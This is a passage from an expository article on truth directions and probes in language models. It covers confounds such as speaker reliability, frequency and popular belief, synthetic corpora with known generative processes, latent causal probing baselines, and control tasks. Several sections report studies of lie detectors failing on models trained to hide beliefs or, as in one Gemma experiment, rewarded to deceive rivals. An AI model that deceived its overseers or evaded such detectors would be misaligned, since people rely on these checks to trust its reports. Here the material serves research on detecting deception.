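# Checking learned truth directions against a training corpus whose generative process is known

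## Truth directions and why natural text cannot verify them

A truth direction is a direction in a language model's internal activity along which true statements separate from false ones. Researchers began to report such directions in large models in 2022. These directions are of interest partly because language models often produce false text, and anyone who could read truth from a model's internal state would not have to rely on its output. But many other properties also separate true sentences from false ones. For example, true sentences more often come from careful writers and more often repeat what most people already think. With ordinary text, nobody can be certain which of these properties a direction tracks. Some researchers have therefore trained models on text generated by a program, so that they know how each sentence was produced.

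### Activations and probes

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next token of a text, where a token is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's weights on very large amounts of text, much of it from the web, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. This procedure does not favour truth as such, since a false sentence on a web page is as good a training example as a true one. Truth can still help with prediction because much text describes how things are, so it is at least reasonable to look for some trace of truth inside the network.

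*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) uses the phrase "Mike Trout plays for the" to illustrate how a language model works. The model turns each token into a fixed-length list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers. Each layer recomputes the list for each token, using only that token's current list and the lists of earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model uses the list for "the" to compute probabilities for the next token, and "Angels" should rank high. A token's list at a given layer is called an activation. Because information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, anything the model computes about a whole sentence can appear only at the sentence's end, so researchers usually take the activation at the last word or the full stop.

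An activation with several thousand entries is a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. A probe is a small classifier that researchers fit to such points in order to read off some property of the text, here whether a statement is true. The network itself stays as it was. Most probes in this literature are linear, which means that they rest on a single direction θ and ask how far along it an activation x lies. Logistic regression is the commonest kind:

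p(x) = σ(θ·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The product θ·x is one number, b shifts the threshold, and σ converts the result to a probability. Given a set of activations labelled "true" or "false", an optimiser finds the θ and b that maximise the probability of the correct labels.

The other common form needs no optimiser. One averages the activations of the true statements (μ⁺) and of the false ones (μ⁻) and subtracts:

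θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

With the data centred on zero, p(x) = σ(θ·x) then serves as a probe. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) explains why logistic regression and the difference of means can give different directions. Suppose a second feature varies independently of truth, but its direction is not at right angles to the truth direction. Logistic regression tilts θ to cancel interference from the second feature, which improves classification but moves θ away from the truth direction. The difference of means does not tilt, because an independent feature averages out in the subtraction. (For new data of the same kind, σ(θ·Σ⁻¹x) restores the tilt, where θ is the difference of means and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations within each class.) If true statements carry more of the second feature than false ones do, the independence assumption fails and the difference of means includes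 that feature too.

### The early reports, and the trouble with "not"

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a truth direction without using any labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), writes out each yes-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" (x⁺) and once with "No" (x⁻). It subtracts the average activation of each group, so that the words "Yes" and "No" should not themselves give the answer away, and then fits a linear probe that makes the following quantity small:

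(p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)))² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term pushes the probabilities of a statement and its negation to sum to one, as they should. The second keeps the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. On average over ten datasets and five models, CCS reached 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own answers after calibration. When the researchers put several wrongly answered questions before the prompt, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the CCS probe on the same model held steady (82.1% before, 83.8% after). This result is more suggestive, because the activations apparently still carried the right answer when the output was wrong.

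Other groups fitted probes to labelled statements. Azaria and Mitchell, whose method Levinstein and Herrmann reconstruct, trained small multi-layer networks rather than linear probes on statements about subjects such as animals, cities and companies. The networks did well when each was tested on a subject missing from its training data. Marks and Tegmark used simple statements such as "The city of X is in Y" and three of Meta's LLaMA-2 models. In the two larger models, probes fitted only to comparisons of numbers classified statements about Spanish vocabulary with over 95% accuracy. A later forum post, *How well do truth probes generalise?*, compared eight ways of fitting a probe on 18 datasets in Llama-2-13b-chat. Of the probes from middle and late layers, 36% recovered more than 80% of the accuracy attainable by fitting a probe directly to the target dataset. The best one, a difference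 of means, recovered 92.8%. A probe that detected only subject matter probably could not transfer from numbers to Spanish vocabulary.

Doubts about these probes arose early, starting with how they handled negation. Levinstein and Herrmann refitted the labelled probes on LLaMA 30b. Last-layer probes fitted to six other subjects classified scientific facts with an accuracy of .826, but their accuracy fell to .408 on negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". When the researchers added the original facts and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated facts was still only .526 at the last layer and .601 at the best layer.

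A score below one half is more informative than a score of one half, because it suggests that the probe responds to something that correlates positively with truth in plain sentences and negatively in negated ones. This could be how well the words fit together, since "Paris" and "France" belong together whether or not a "not" stands between them. Marks and Tegmark found that the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigns to a statement correlates with its truth at r = .85 for their sentences about cities and at r = −.63 for the negations of those sentences. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the two sets separate in opposite directions in early layers, at right angles further on, and along a shared axis in later layers. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questions the pessimistic reading and proposes that success on negation depends more on the language model than on the probe, though it uses a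 lenient criterion for success, counting any ranking of true above false that beats chance. Larger models may not have this difficulty with negation, but many other features can still stand in for truth.

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove that the CCS loss does not favor truth over other yes-no properties of the questions. For any such property h, however irrelevant, they define a probe by p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The first term of the CCS formula becomes (h − h)² = 0, and the second is also 0 because either h or 1 − h is 0, so every such probe reaches the lowest possible loss. The proof shows that these probes exist, but not that the fitting procedure finds them, so the researchers also ran experiments. They gave the model Chinchilla-70B film reviews to classify as positive or negative and ended each prompt with "Banana"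 or "Shed" at random. Accuracy on the reviews dropped to 50%, and many of the CCS probes sorted the prompts by the random word instead. When the prompts included a randomly chosen opinion from a character named Alice, the probes predicted her opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, so her opinion may have been more than a distraction, but a probe that reports an expert's opinion is still not a truth probe.

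### What truth travels with in natural text

Labels would have helped in the Alice experiment because Alice's opinion was unrelated to the right answer. In natural text, however, truth is confounded with other properties. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) lists style, topic and frequency in the corpus. Speaker and popular belief are also confounds.

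The speaker matters because some authors are right far more often than others. Any clue about the type of source helps a network predict text, and a direction for "reliable source" would separate true statements from false ones quite well without representing the truth of any single statement. Encyclopedias and casual posts differ in both style and accuracy, so a probe may detect, as Levinstein and Herrmann suggest, whether a sentence is true and sounds like Wikipedia, rather than truth alone. Accuracy also varies by topic, with more falsehoods on pages about miracle cures than on pages about prime numbers.

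Frequency is the confound that researchers have tested most directly. People repeat a true claim about a well-known city many times, while each possible false claim about it is rare, so truth is correlated with probable wording. Marks and Tegmark fitted probes to text that was neither true nor false but had either a likely or an unlikely last word. These probes did worse than chance on datasets where truth and probability were negatively correlated, whereas probes fitted to true and false statements often still performed well, so likely wording does not fully explain the results in LLaMA-2. Plausibility, a related confound, is harder to remove. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) computed difference-of-means directions for whether an argument is valid and for whether its content is believable. The alignment between the two directions was 0.53 to 0.64,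 while comparisons with other concepts gave values between −0.17 and 0.13.

Popular belief is the worst case because it almost always matches the truth on statements that researchers can safely label. Marks and Tegmark concede that they cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed" with their data, and *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) gives the same warning about probes in general. One way to separate the two is to test claims that were widely believed in past eras but no longer are. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) does this and reports that a probe for "era-believed" against "era-false" statements is nearly orthogonal to its truth probe. This is some evidence that a model can represent belief and truth separately, but it does not cover the present-day beliefs that coincide with truth in a probe's training data.

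### Why better labels do not help

Correcting the labels does not help distinguish truth from a property that agrees with it on every sentence in the set, because relabeling doesn't change which properties occur together. Even if every label is correct, that property matches every label too, so a probe for it scores exactly as well as a probe for truth.

Stricter labelling may even make the problem worse. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a researcher who wants unambiguous labels has to exclude sentences like "France is hexagonal" and anything on which experts disagree. The true sentences that remain are checkable, uncontroversial and found in textbooks, so the stricter the labelling, the more closely truth coincides with these other properties. Careless labelling doesn't help either, because a probe for common belief may then fit the labels better than a probe for truth.

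A more promising idea is to change the sentences. Negations separate truth from probable wording, and collections of popular misconceptions should separate it from what people believe. *How well do truth probes generalise?* tried the latter with TruthfulQA, a set of questions with tempting wrong answers, and found that 94.6% of the probes that transferred well measured something beyond the likelihood of the text. In the discussion underneath, though, the author doubted that the test can tell truth from what humans think, and a reader complained that some of the official answers are disputable.

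Testing whether a direction tracks truth or the reliability of the source requires sentences where the two differ, such as a false statement from a reliable source or a true one from an unreliable source. Choosing them requires knowing how reliable the sources in the training text were, and nobody has such figures for a corpus of web pages. A researcher can invent a speaker for a test prompt, but this doesn't change the training corpus, and the researcher cannot look up what text the network was trained on under similar names or in a similar tone.

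### Writing the corpus instead

The figures exist if researchers write the program that generates the corpus, which is called the corpus's generative process. In the program Ravfogel and colleagues use, every subject has exactly one correct attribute, and a hidden bit decides whether the program prints correct attributes or random ones. The hidden bit is a latent variable, meaning that it affects the text but doesn't appear in it.

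In a small example, a program generates sentences from two speakers, or agents, using a table of four facts: the capital of Velda is Orun, the capital of Tarn is Miske, brall is red, and sorn is grey. Ada has a reliability of 0.9, meaning that she states the fact in the table nine times out of ten, and Bo has a reliability of 0.2. For each line, the program picks an agent, a topic and a subject, draws a random number to decide whether the agent is correct, and prints the sentence.

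| Line | Text in the corpus | Agent | Agent's reliability | Topic | Truth value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ada: The capital of Velda is Orun. | Ada | 0.9 | capitals | true |
| 2 | Ada: The colour of brall is red. | Ada | 0.9 | minerals | true |
| 3 | Ada: The capital of Tarn is Orun. | Ada | 0.9 | capitals | false |
| 4 | Bo: The capital of Velda is Miske. | Bo | 0.2 | capitals | false |
| 5 | Bo: The colour of brall is grey. | Bo | 0.2 | minerals | false |
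| 6 | Bo: The colour of sorn is grey. | Bo | 0.2 | minerals | true |

The network trains only on the text, and the researchers keep the other columns. In lines 1, 2, 4 and 5, the reliable agent, Ada, is right and the unreliable one, Bo, is wrong, so these lines cannot be used to distinguish truth value from reliability. Lines 3 and 6 can, because Ada is wrong there and Bo is right. Examples like these, where two variables that usually agree differ, are called conflict cases, and the program can generate as many as a test requires. It could also vary the style of the sentences or how often each fact appears.

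"Truth" in such a corpus means only agreement with the program's table. Velda is invented, so a network trained on these lines has learned nothing about the real world. Ravfogel and colleagues identify truth with the attribute that occurs most often with a subject in training. That definition matches the table as long as errors are rare or scattered, but it would not if Bo spoke much more often than Ada and always told the same lie. The table also does not show what the network has stored. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) argues that truth probes on ordinary models may capture the model's own judgement of a claim, which can be wrong. With a generator, one can at least count how often the network's answers differ from the table.

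We can check which column a direction matches by looking at how it groups the lines. A direction for truth value puts lines 1, 2 and 6 on one side, a direction for reliability groups lines 1, 2 and 3, and a direction for topic groups lines 1, 3 and 4.

A match does not by itself show that the model uses the direction. Levinstein and Herrmann give the analogy of a forecaster whose uncle's stock tips are always wrong. The forecaster predicts the market well by reversing every tip, but the uncle neither believes these predictions nor trades on them. Similarly, a probe may extract something from the activations that plays no part in producing the network's output. To test whether the model uses the direction, researchers have to change the activations or the training data and measure the effect on the output.

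An answer from a toy corpus may not hold for a model trained on the web, since results in this field often fail to transfer even between ordinary models and tasks. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models that had learned to hide beliefs which their written reasoning revealed. Every detector based on activations did much worse on these models than on models that had merely been prompted to lie. Researchers also disagree about whether web-trained models have one truth direction for all domains. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) find that the direction changes with layer, task and instructions, while in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) find that general and domain-specific directions coexist.

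## What a known generative process allows a probe to show

Researchers who know the hidden columns of a corpus can fit a probe to any of them. In the corpus of statements by Ada and Bo, they could label each activation with the truth value, agent or topic of its line and measure how well a probe predicts the label. A high score would have two possible explanations. The model may have learned to compute the variable while training to predict text, or the probe, which is given the labels, may have learned to compute it from other information in the activations, such as which words the line contains. *Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) describes a way to distinguish these explanations when the generative process is known. The method does not by itself show whether a direction follows truth value or something correlated with it, because separating those two depends on how researchers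 choose the examples.

### The corpus as a causal model

A structural causal model is a diagram of how data come about. Each variable is a node, an arrow runs from a cause to its effect, and a missing arrow means one variable has no direct effect on another. In the Ada and Bo corpus, the agent determines the reliability, and the reliability and a random draw determine the truth value. The program then prints a sentence determined by the truth value, the subject and the table of facts. Reliability and truth value are the latent variables.

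Jin and Rinard's own corpus concerns a robot on an eight-by-eight grid, a setting they had also used in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2023). Each example contains the starting grid, the final grid and a short program that takes the robot from one to the other. The programs use five actions: move, turn right, turn left, put down a marker and pick one up. The grids in between are the latent variables, since the text never includes them. Tracking them could still help a model that only predicts tokens. For instance, if the robot is one square short of its goal, the last action is probably "move".

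The hypothesis is that a model trained on such text learns to represent the latent variables behind it. The same reasoning applies to truth, since a model can more easily predict the word after "Ada: The capital of Velda is" if it has stored the fact and has some estimate of Ada's reliability.

### Bound and free outcomes

The training text may not determine the value of every latent variable. Jin and Rinard consider a set of candidate processes that share the same variables, and keep those that could have produced the training data. An outcome is bound if all of these processes give the latent variable the same value in that case, and free if the values differ. Suppose the only training example contains the actions "put marker" and "turn right". The actions may do what their names suggest, or "put marker" could make the robot jump to a random square and "turn right" could make it return,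 put down a marker and then turn. Both accounts fit the text, but the robot's position after the first action differs between them.

The distinction exposes a problem with the Ada and Bo corpus, where every question has two possible answers. If we reverse the whole table, so that the capital of Velda is Miske, brall is grey and so on, and change Ada's reliability from 0.9 to 0.1 and Bo's from 0.2 to 0.8, the program will print the same sentences just as often. The corpus therefore doesn't determine which answers are true without a further assumption, such as that agents are right more than half the time on average. Having more possible answers also helps. With twenty capitals and errors chosen at random, even Bo names the right capital 20% of the time and each wrong one only about 4% of the time, so the right answer is the most common one for both speakers.

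A probe fitted and tested on bound outcomes measures what the model has learned about matters its training data settle. Testing the same probe on free outcomes measures how the model's representations extend to cases the data leave open. Jin and Rinard call this inductive bias, and they report that their model's representations generalised to new sequences of actions.

### Replacing a second model with a second probe

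The true process, M, affects a probe's accuracy in three ways. It generates the model's training text, supplies the labels for fitting the probe, and supplies the labels for scoring it. Only the first bears on the hypothesis. To isolate it, researchers could train a second model on text from an altered process, M′, but still fit and score the probe on M. The drop in accuracy would show how much the first model's training contributed. However, training a second copy of a large model would cost far too much.

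Jin and Rinard's solution involves four accuracies, of which the researchers measure only the two in the top row:

| | Probe fitted and scored on M | Probe fitted and scored on M′ |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on M | a | b |
| Model trained on M′ | c | d |

The quantity of interest is a − c, because only the model's training differs between these two cells. M′ counts as a valid baseline if two inequalities hold:

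d ≥ a and b ≥ c

The first inequality means that a matched model and probe do at least as well on M′ as on M. The second means that a mismatched pair also does at least as well when the probe's examples come from M′. Together, they require that M′ be no harder to probe than M. The proposition then states that if a − b is positive, so is a − c. This holds because a is greater than b, and b is at least c. The first inequality gives the corresponding result for a model trained on M′, since d ≥ a > b. The difference a − b is also a cautious estimate, because a − c is at least as large.

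Both probes have the same design, so the comparison accounts for a probe's own ability to learn the task, and researchers aren't limited to linear probes. However, they have to argue for the inequalities, because they wanted to avoid measuring c and d.

### The grid-world test

Jin and Rinard trained a transformer with 350 million parameters on the robot corpus and fitted probes for the robot's position, its heading and whether it faced a rock. For M′, they permuted the meanings of the actions, so that "move", for example, might execute a turn. This is a natural choice because the altered language is the original with the names exchanged. It should therefore be just as easy to learn, and a mismatch should lower probe accuracy about equally in either direction.

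The baseline changed the ranking of the probing tasks. On one task, a one-layer probe reached about 48% accuracy and a two-layer probe 51%. On another, they reached 52% and 58%. The baseline probes reached about 36% on the first task and 48 to 51% on the second, although the model had no reason to learn the altered meanings. The accuracy attributable to the model's training, a − b, was therefore about 12 and 15 percentage points on the first task but only 4 and 7 on the second. Raw accuracy would have suggested that the model represented the second task's variables better, but any probe of the same kind could have achieved much of that score.

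Another baseline, which swapped only "turn left" and "turn right", gave no positive difference. This does not refute the hypothesis, because a positive a − b implies that the model's training contributed, but a difference of zero implies nothing. The difference was probably zero because the swapped path is easy to compute from the real one. A robot that faces north and executes "turn right, move" ends up one square to the east, or one square to the west under the swapped meanings. As long as no edge or obstacle interferes, the two paths are mirror images, so a model that tracks the real path perfectly gives the probe nearly everything it needs to compute the swapped one, and b rises to about the same level as a. A useful baseline has to assign latent values that are hard to compute from the true ones.

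### A baseline for truth

For a corpus of facts, the obvious way to make M′ is to shuffle the table of facts. Velda gets another city as its capital, each mineral gets another colour, and the rest of the program, including the agents, topics and reliabilities, stays the same. If the names are invented and the program treats them all alike, the shuffled corpus should be as easy to learn as the original, so the argument for the two inequalities is the same as for the permuted actions.

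With twenty capitals, most statements that are false in the shuffled table are also false in the original, so knowing the original truth value hardly helps a probe predict the new one. If each question had only two answers, this baseline would fail for the same reason as the left-right swap, because a probe could get the new labels by reversing the old ones.

Anything that M′ leaves unchanged cancels out in a − b. Ada is right nine times out of ten under either table, so a probe that only detects Ada scores about 90% on her lines in both runs and adds nothing to the difference. Topic and style cancel in the same way, but frequency does not, because the model rarely saw the shuffled pairings in training. To remove the effect of frequency, the program would have to print some false statements as often as true ones.

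A positive difference would show that the model has learned something about the table, but not that the fitted direction represents truth alone, because a probe can use both truth and reliability.

### A confounded probe, worked through

The following example is an illustration; its numbers are worked out here and come from no published experiment. Suppose that activations have only two coordinates:

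x = t(1, 0) + s(0, 3) + noise

Here t is the truth value of the statement (+1 for true, −1 for false) and s is the type of agent (+1 for reliable, −1 for unreliable). The noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 on each axis. The model represents truth clearly along the horizontal axis, but it represents agent type three times as strongly along the vertical axis. Half of the statements are true, and half of the agents are reliable. The correlation between t and s is 0.8, so they agree in 90% of the examples and disagree in the other 10%, the conflict cases.

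Among true statements, s averages 0.8, so the mean activation is (1, 2.4). Among false ones it is (−1, −2.4). The difference of means is therefore

θ = (2, 4.8)

The cosine between θ and the truth axis is 2/5.2, or 0.38, so θ lies much closer to the agent axis. The probe still scores about 90% on ordinary data because it classifies nearly every example correctly when t and s agree. Its accuracy is about 0% when they conflict. For example, a true statement from an unreliable agent scores 2 × 1 − 4.8 × 3 = −12.4, with noise of only 2.6, so the probe almost always labels it false.

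For new data of the same kind, Marks and Tegmark correct the direction θ by dividing by the covariance within each class. Within the true statements, the first coordinate varies only through noise, with a variance of 0.25. The second also varies with the agent, so its variance is 9 × (1 − 0.8²) + 0.25 = 3.49. Dividing each entry of θ by the corresponding variance gives (8, 1.38), which is the same direction as (4, 0.69). This direction is close to the truth axis and scores about 83% on conflict cases.

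The corrected probe still partly tracks agent type, and ordinary test data will not reveal this. The corrected probe scores 98.2% on such data, while a probe exactly along the truth axis would score 97.7%, because agent type is useful evidence about truth as long as the two are correlated. A researcher choosing between them by accuracy would therefore pick the corrected probe, even though its direction is slightly off.

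Changing the correlation shows how the two methods fail. The table gives accuracy on conflict cases, for fitting data with the stated correlation:

| Correlation of t and s | Difference of means | Divided by covariance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 0.1 | 57.6% | 97.4% |
| 0.5 | about 0% | 95.3% |
| 0.8 | about 0% | 83.0% |
| 0.9 | about 0% | 47.5% |
| 1 | about 0% | about 0% |

When t and s are balanced against each other, both methods recover the truth axis. As the correlation rises, the difference of means gets worse almost immediately because agent type is so strongly represented, and it falls below one half at a correlation of just over 0.11. The corrected probe keeps working at much higher correlations. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, found a similar pattern in real models. They used a grammar to generate sentences with known sentiment,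 subject area, tense and voice, varied the correlation between pairs of these properties, and fitted logistic regression probes to two language models. The quality of the probes held up to a correlation of about 0.5 and then declined.

A probe can use the agent even when truth alone would give it a perfect score. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that this can happen with classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance between the boundary and the nearest examples. Suppose the intended feature separates the classes completely, but a second feature also has the right sign on the examples nearest the boundary. Adding a little of the second feature pushes those examples further from the boundary. This widens the margin, so the classifier uses both features even though doing so does not improve its accuracy. Logistic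 regression tends towards the same solution on separable data.

Nor does dividing by the covariance always help. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, analyse ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty λ on large weights. Along each principal direction of the activations (the axes on which they vary independently), the weight is

w = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

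where n is the number of examples. With no penalty, the fit divides by the full variance, which for two classes gives the corrected direction above. With a very large penalty, the variance hardly matters and the result approaches the difference of means. In the example, a value of λ/n above about 0.27 is enough to push accuracy on conflict cases below one half, so a heavier penalty does harm.

Emneby and colleagues met the opposite problem in a small transformer trained on the output of a hidden Markov model, a simple random process whose states never appear in its output. The states can't be inferred with certainty, but the researchers could compute exactly how probable each one was given the output so far, and they fitted their probes to these probabilities. The probe without a penalty had the lowest error, but its weight lay on directions along which the activations barely varied, because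 dividing by a tiny variance had magnified tiny correlations. Changing the activations along those directions had almost no effect on the transformer's output. A moderate penalty fixed the problem. The right penalty therefore depends on whether the misleading feature is strong or faint, which a researcher usually doesn't know in advance. Balancing the data avoids the agent problem whatever the penalty.

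### Designing the examples

The most direct remedy is a crossed design, in which every value of one variable occurs equally often with every value of the others. For Ada and Bo, this means as many false statements as true ones from each speaker on each topic. The program would seldom produce such a set by default, but researchers can configure it to do so. They should cross the variables in the fitting set as well as the test set, because the agent's effect then cancels in the difference of means. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) makes this argument for a balanced set of contrasting examples and notes that it holds even when two concepts were perfectly confounded in the training data. However, the argument assumes that the activations have separate components for the two concepts, and training on perfectly confounded data does little to produce them.

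*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026), a study of whether models recognise tests, shows what happens when purpose and format are not crossed. Researchers usually compare benchmark questions with casual requests, which differ in both purpose and format. Probes trained on this contrast reach almost 100% accuracy simply by using the format. The study therefore rewrote the prompts to cover all four combinations (evaluation and ordinary use, each in benchmark and casual format) and trained a second set of probes on the pooled data, where format no longer predicts the label.

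Even with crossing, conflict cases need to be scored separately. In the worked example, the 90% average combines near-perfect accuracy on nine tenths of the data with near-total failure on the rest, but the average alone looks like that of a good probe with some noise. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) introduces three test sets of conflict cases. In one, earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, which makes the false answer more likely. In another, the model plays a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13. In the last, the correct answer breaks a formatting instruction, for example by appearing in round brackets instead of square ones, and the wrong answer follows it. Each of the eight probes tested, all taken from earlier work, failed on at least one set. All eight were linear and differed mainly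 in their training data, which suggests that the choice of examples deserves more attention than the choice of classifier.

A score on conflict cases can also distinguish a probe that has learned nothing from one that has learned the wrong variable. A probe that tracks neither truth nor reliability should score about 50% on these cases, while a pure reliability probe should score close to 0%. Both would average about 50% over a full crossed test.

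Researchers also need to hold out whole agents and topics, not just individual lines. If Ada appears in both the fitting set and the test set, a probe may learn only that lines with her name are usually true. The test agents should appear in the model's training corpus but not in the probe's fitting set, because the model has no information about the reliability of agents outside its corpus. *CG-Probes* (2026) held out topics in messages from hospital patients, assigning each cluster of topics to only one of the training, validation and evaluation sets. Otherwise a probe could grade messages by topic alone, since a message about liver metastases differs from one about parking in almost every respect. The study also paired messages that shared a topic but had different grades, so that a difference between class averages would not reflect topic.

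Comparisons between models or prompts can also mislead if researchers fit a new probe each time. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gave one model different instructions about when to deceive. On one version of the instructions, a newly fitted truth probe and a probe fitted earlier on another version both classified the honest examples perfectly. On the deceptive examples, the new probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the earlier one 0.986. (AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) The model's weights and the examples were the same in both cases, but the fitted direction differed.

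### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested how much a probe can learn on its own by training it on random labels. Their main real task was to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. Because these tags reflect nothing about language, a probe can learn them only by memorising words. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

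On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5, so its slightly higher accuracy on parts of speech was much weaker evidence about ELMo. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) but more selective (31.4), perhaps because the first layer makes it easier to identify individual words.

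*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks give a word like "love" one fixed tag, while in real English it may be a noun or a verb. The ideal control probe only memorises, so the control task is not really like the linguistic one. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy fell substantially when the researchers probed a model with random weights. The control score therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, and subtracting it does not cleanly remove the probe's contribution. Jin and Rinard's baseline improves on this because M′ is a process as structured as M and the inequalities state what the subtraction requires.

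A random-label control is also less useful for a difference of means, which has no optimiser and little capacity to memorise. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) makes this point about directions computed on one dataset and applied unchanged to another, where the main danger is a confound in the first dataset.

A more recent version of the control can target a specific confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to separate hidden states that led to success from those that led to failure. Since the success rate varied with a state's position in the text, a probe could score well by recognising positions. One control gave every state at a position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate but randomised which states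 were labelled successes. All 50 probes at the study's main layers beat this second control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in the other.

In a truth corpus, agents can take the place of positions. A researcher would shuffle the truth labels among Ada's statements and, separately, among Bo's. Nine in ten of Ada's statements would still be labeled true, but which ones would be random. A probe that detects only the speaker does as well on these labels as on the real ones, so any advantage on the real labels must come from something that varies between statements by the same agent. That could still be topic or frequency, unless the researcher also shuffles within groups of statements that share a topic and have similar frequency.

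### When two variables never differ

None of these methods can separate two variables that agree on every example. In the worked example, when the correlation is 1, the two fitted directions are identical and both fail completely on conflict cases. More data of the same kind would only make the estimate of this shared direction more precise.

Jayabahu calls this situation perfect aliasing and shows it in a controlled game. A model receives a secret bit and should report it truthfully to an ally but give the opposite value to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a "truth probe" fitted only on these examples is also a probe for the prescribed answer. With rivals, the two are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer must add up to one. In Gemma-2-9B, a Google model that Jayabahu had trained by reward to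 deceive rivals every time, the probe's AUROC for truth was 0.006 at the last layer. Probes fitted on both kinds of example scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the low score did not show that the model had hidden or lost the truth.

The comparison is limited because the mixed probes also had about twice as many examples. Because the prompt states the secret bit, these probes may also read a stored copy of the input rather than anything like a judgement. The fitting data were compatible with either result, so the aliasing doesn't determine how a probe will turn out. In two models that gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, the probes fitted on allies scored 0.815 and 0.969 on truth.

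Jayabahu could fix the problem by adding examples to the probe's data, but the same problem is more serious in the language model's training corpus. Suppose Ada had always told the truth and Bo never had. Truth value and reliability would then match on every line, and a model could predict the text equally well whether it tracked one variable or both. Researchers could still write "Ada: The capital of Velda is Miske" and see which side of a direction it falls on. In Jin and Rinard's terms, though, the outcome would be free. It would show how this model extends its training to a new kind of case, and another model with the same training loss might do the opposite. Changing the activations can show which direction affects the output, but it cannot establish whether that direction represents truth or reliability if the corpus never separates them.

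Mueller and colleagues note that even a couple of examples in which one concept is present without the other make it possible in theory to recover the two separately, though their probes deteriorated long before the concepts were perfectly correlated. This is a practical reason to give Ada a reliability of 0.9 instead of 1. Arithmetic suits such corpora because a program can attribute any number of wrong sums to a truthful agent and right ones to an untruthful agent.

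## Models trained on arithmetic from truthful and untruthful agents

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) appear to have run the earliest arithmetic experiment of this kind, in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*. They trained small transformers on equations from simulated agents, some usually correct and others usually wrong. A probe could then predict whether a model was about to answer truthfully, and did so better when the corpus contained a group of agents who were truthful throughout. The researchers took this as support for a general hypothesis about how language models handle truth. However, a probe that only identified the agents would have produced the same result.

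### The persona hypothesis

Web text describes vaccines both as safe and as deadly, and small changes in the wording of a question can make a language model give either answer. The wording would hardly matter if the model simply repeated the more frequent claim. Jacob Andreas suggested in 2022 that language models infer what sort of agent produced the text so far and continue it in line with that agent's goals and beliefs. Someone who asks why a vaccine is so deadly probably believes it is, so the model's answer follows that belief.

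Joshi and colleagues define a persona as a latent variable that emerges during training and clusters agents by what they have in common. The persona hypothesis is that one such cluster contains agents who are more truthful than others, and that models use it to tell true statements from false ones. For example, Wikipedia and scientific papers share a formal tone and many citations. A model that has grouped them can predict that Wikipedia will be right about a topic that only the scientific papers covered in training. The 2026 paper *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* cites this idea as one reason to think that probes aimed at persona states will transfer better than probes fitted directly to activations.

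If the hypothesis is right, truthfulness should be harder to probe when no group of agents is consistently truthful. This can be tested with a synthetic corpus, which can be generated without consistently truthful groups, whereas nobody can remove them from the web.

### The program and its two corpora

Each line of the arithmetic corpus has the form "a | x op y = z", where a is a token that names the agent and op is an invented operator. Every operator has a true meaning and a false one. The program picks an agent, an operator and the numbers x and y uniformly at random. It then computes z from the true meaning with probability p(a, op), and from the false meaning otherwise.

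Suppose an operator's true meaning is addition and its false meaning is subtraction. For 3 and 2, the true answer is 5 and the false answer is 1. If agent A has p = 0.9 for this operator, the program prints "A | 3 op 2 = 5" nine times out of ten and "A | 3 op 2 = 1" one time out of ten. For agent C, with p = 0.1, the proportions are reversed. A model that has learned both meanings should therefore give 5 a probability of 0.9 after "A | 3 op 2 =" and 0.1 after "C | 3 op 2 =".

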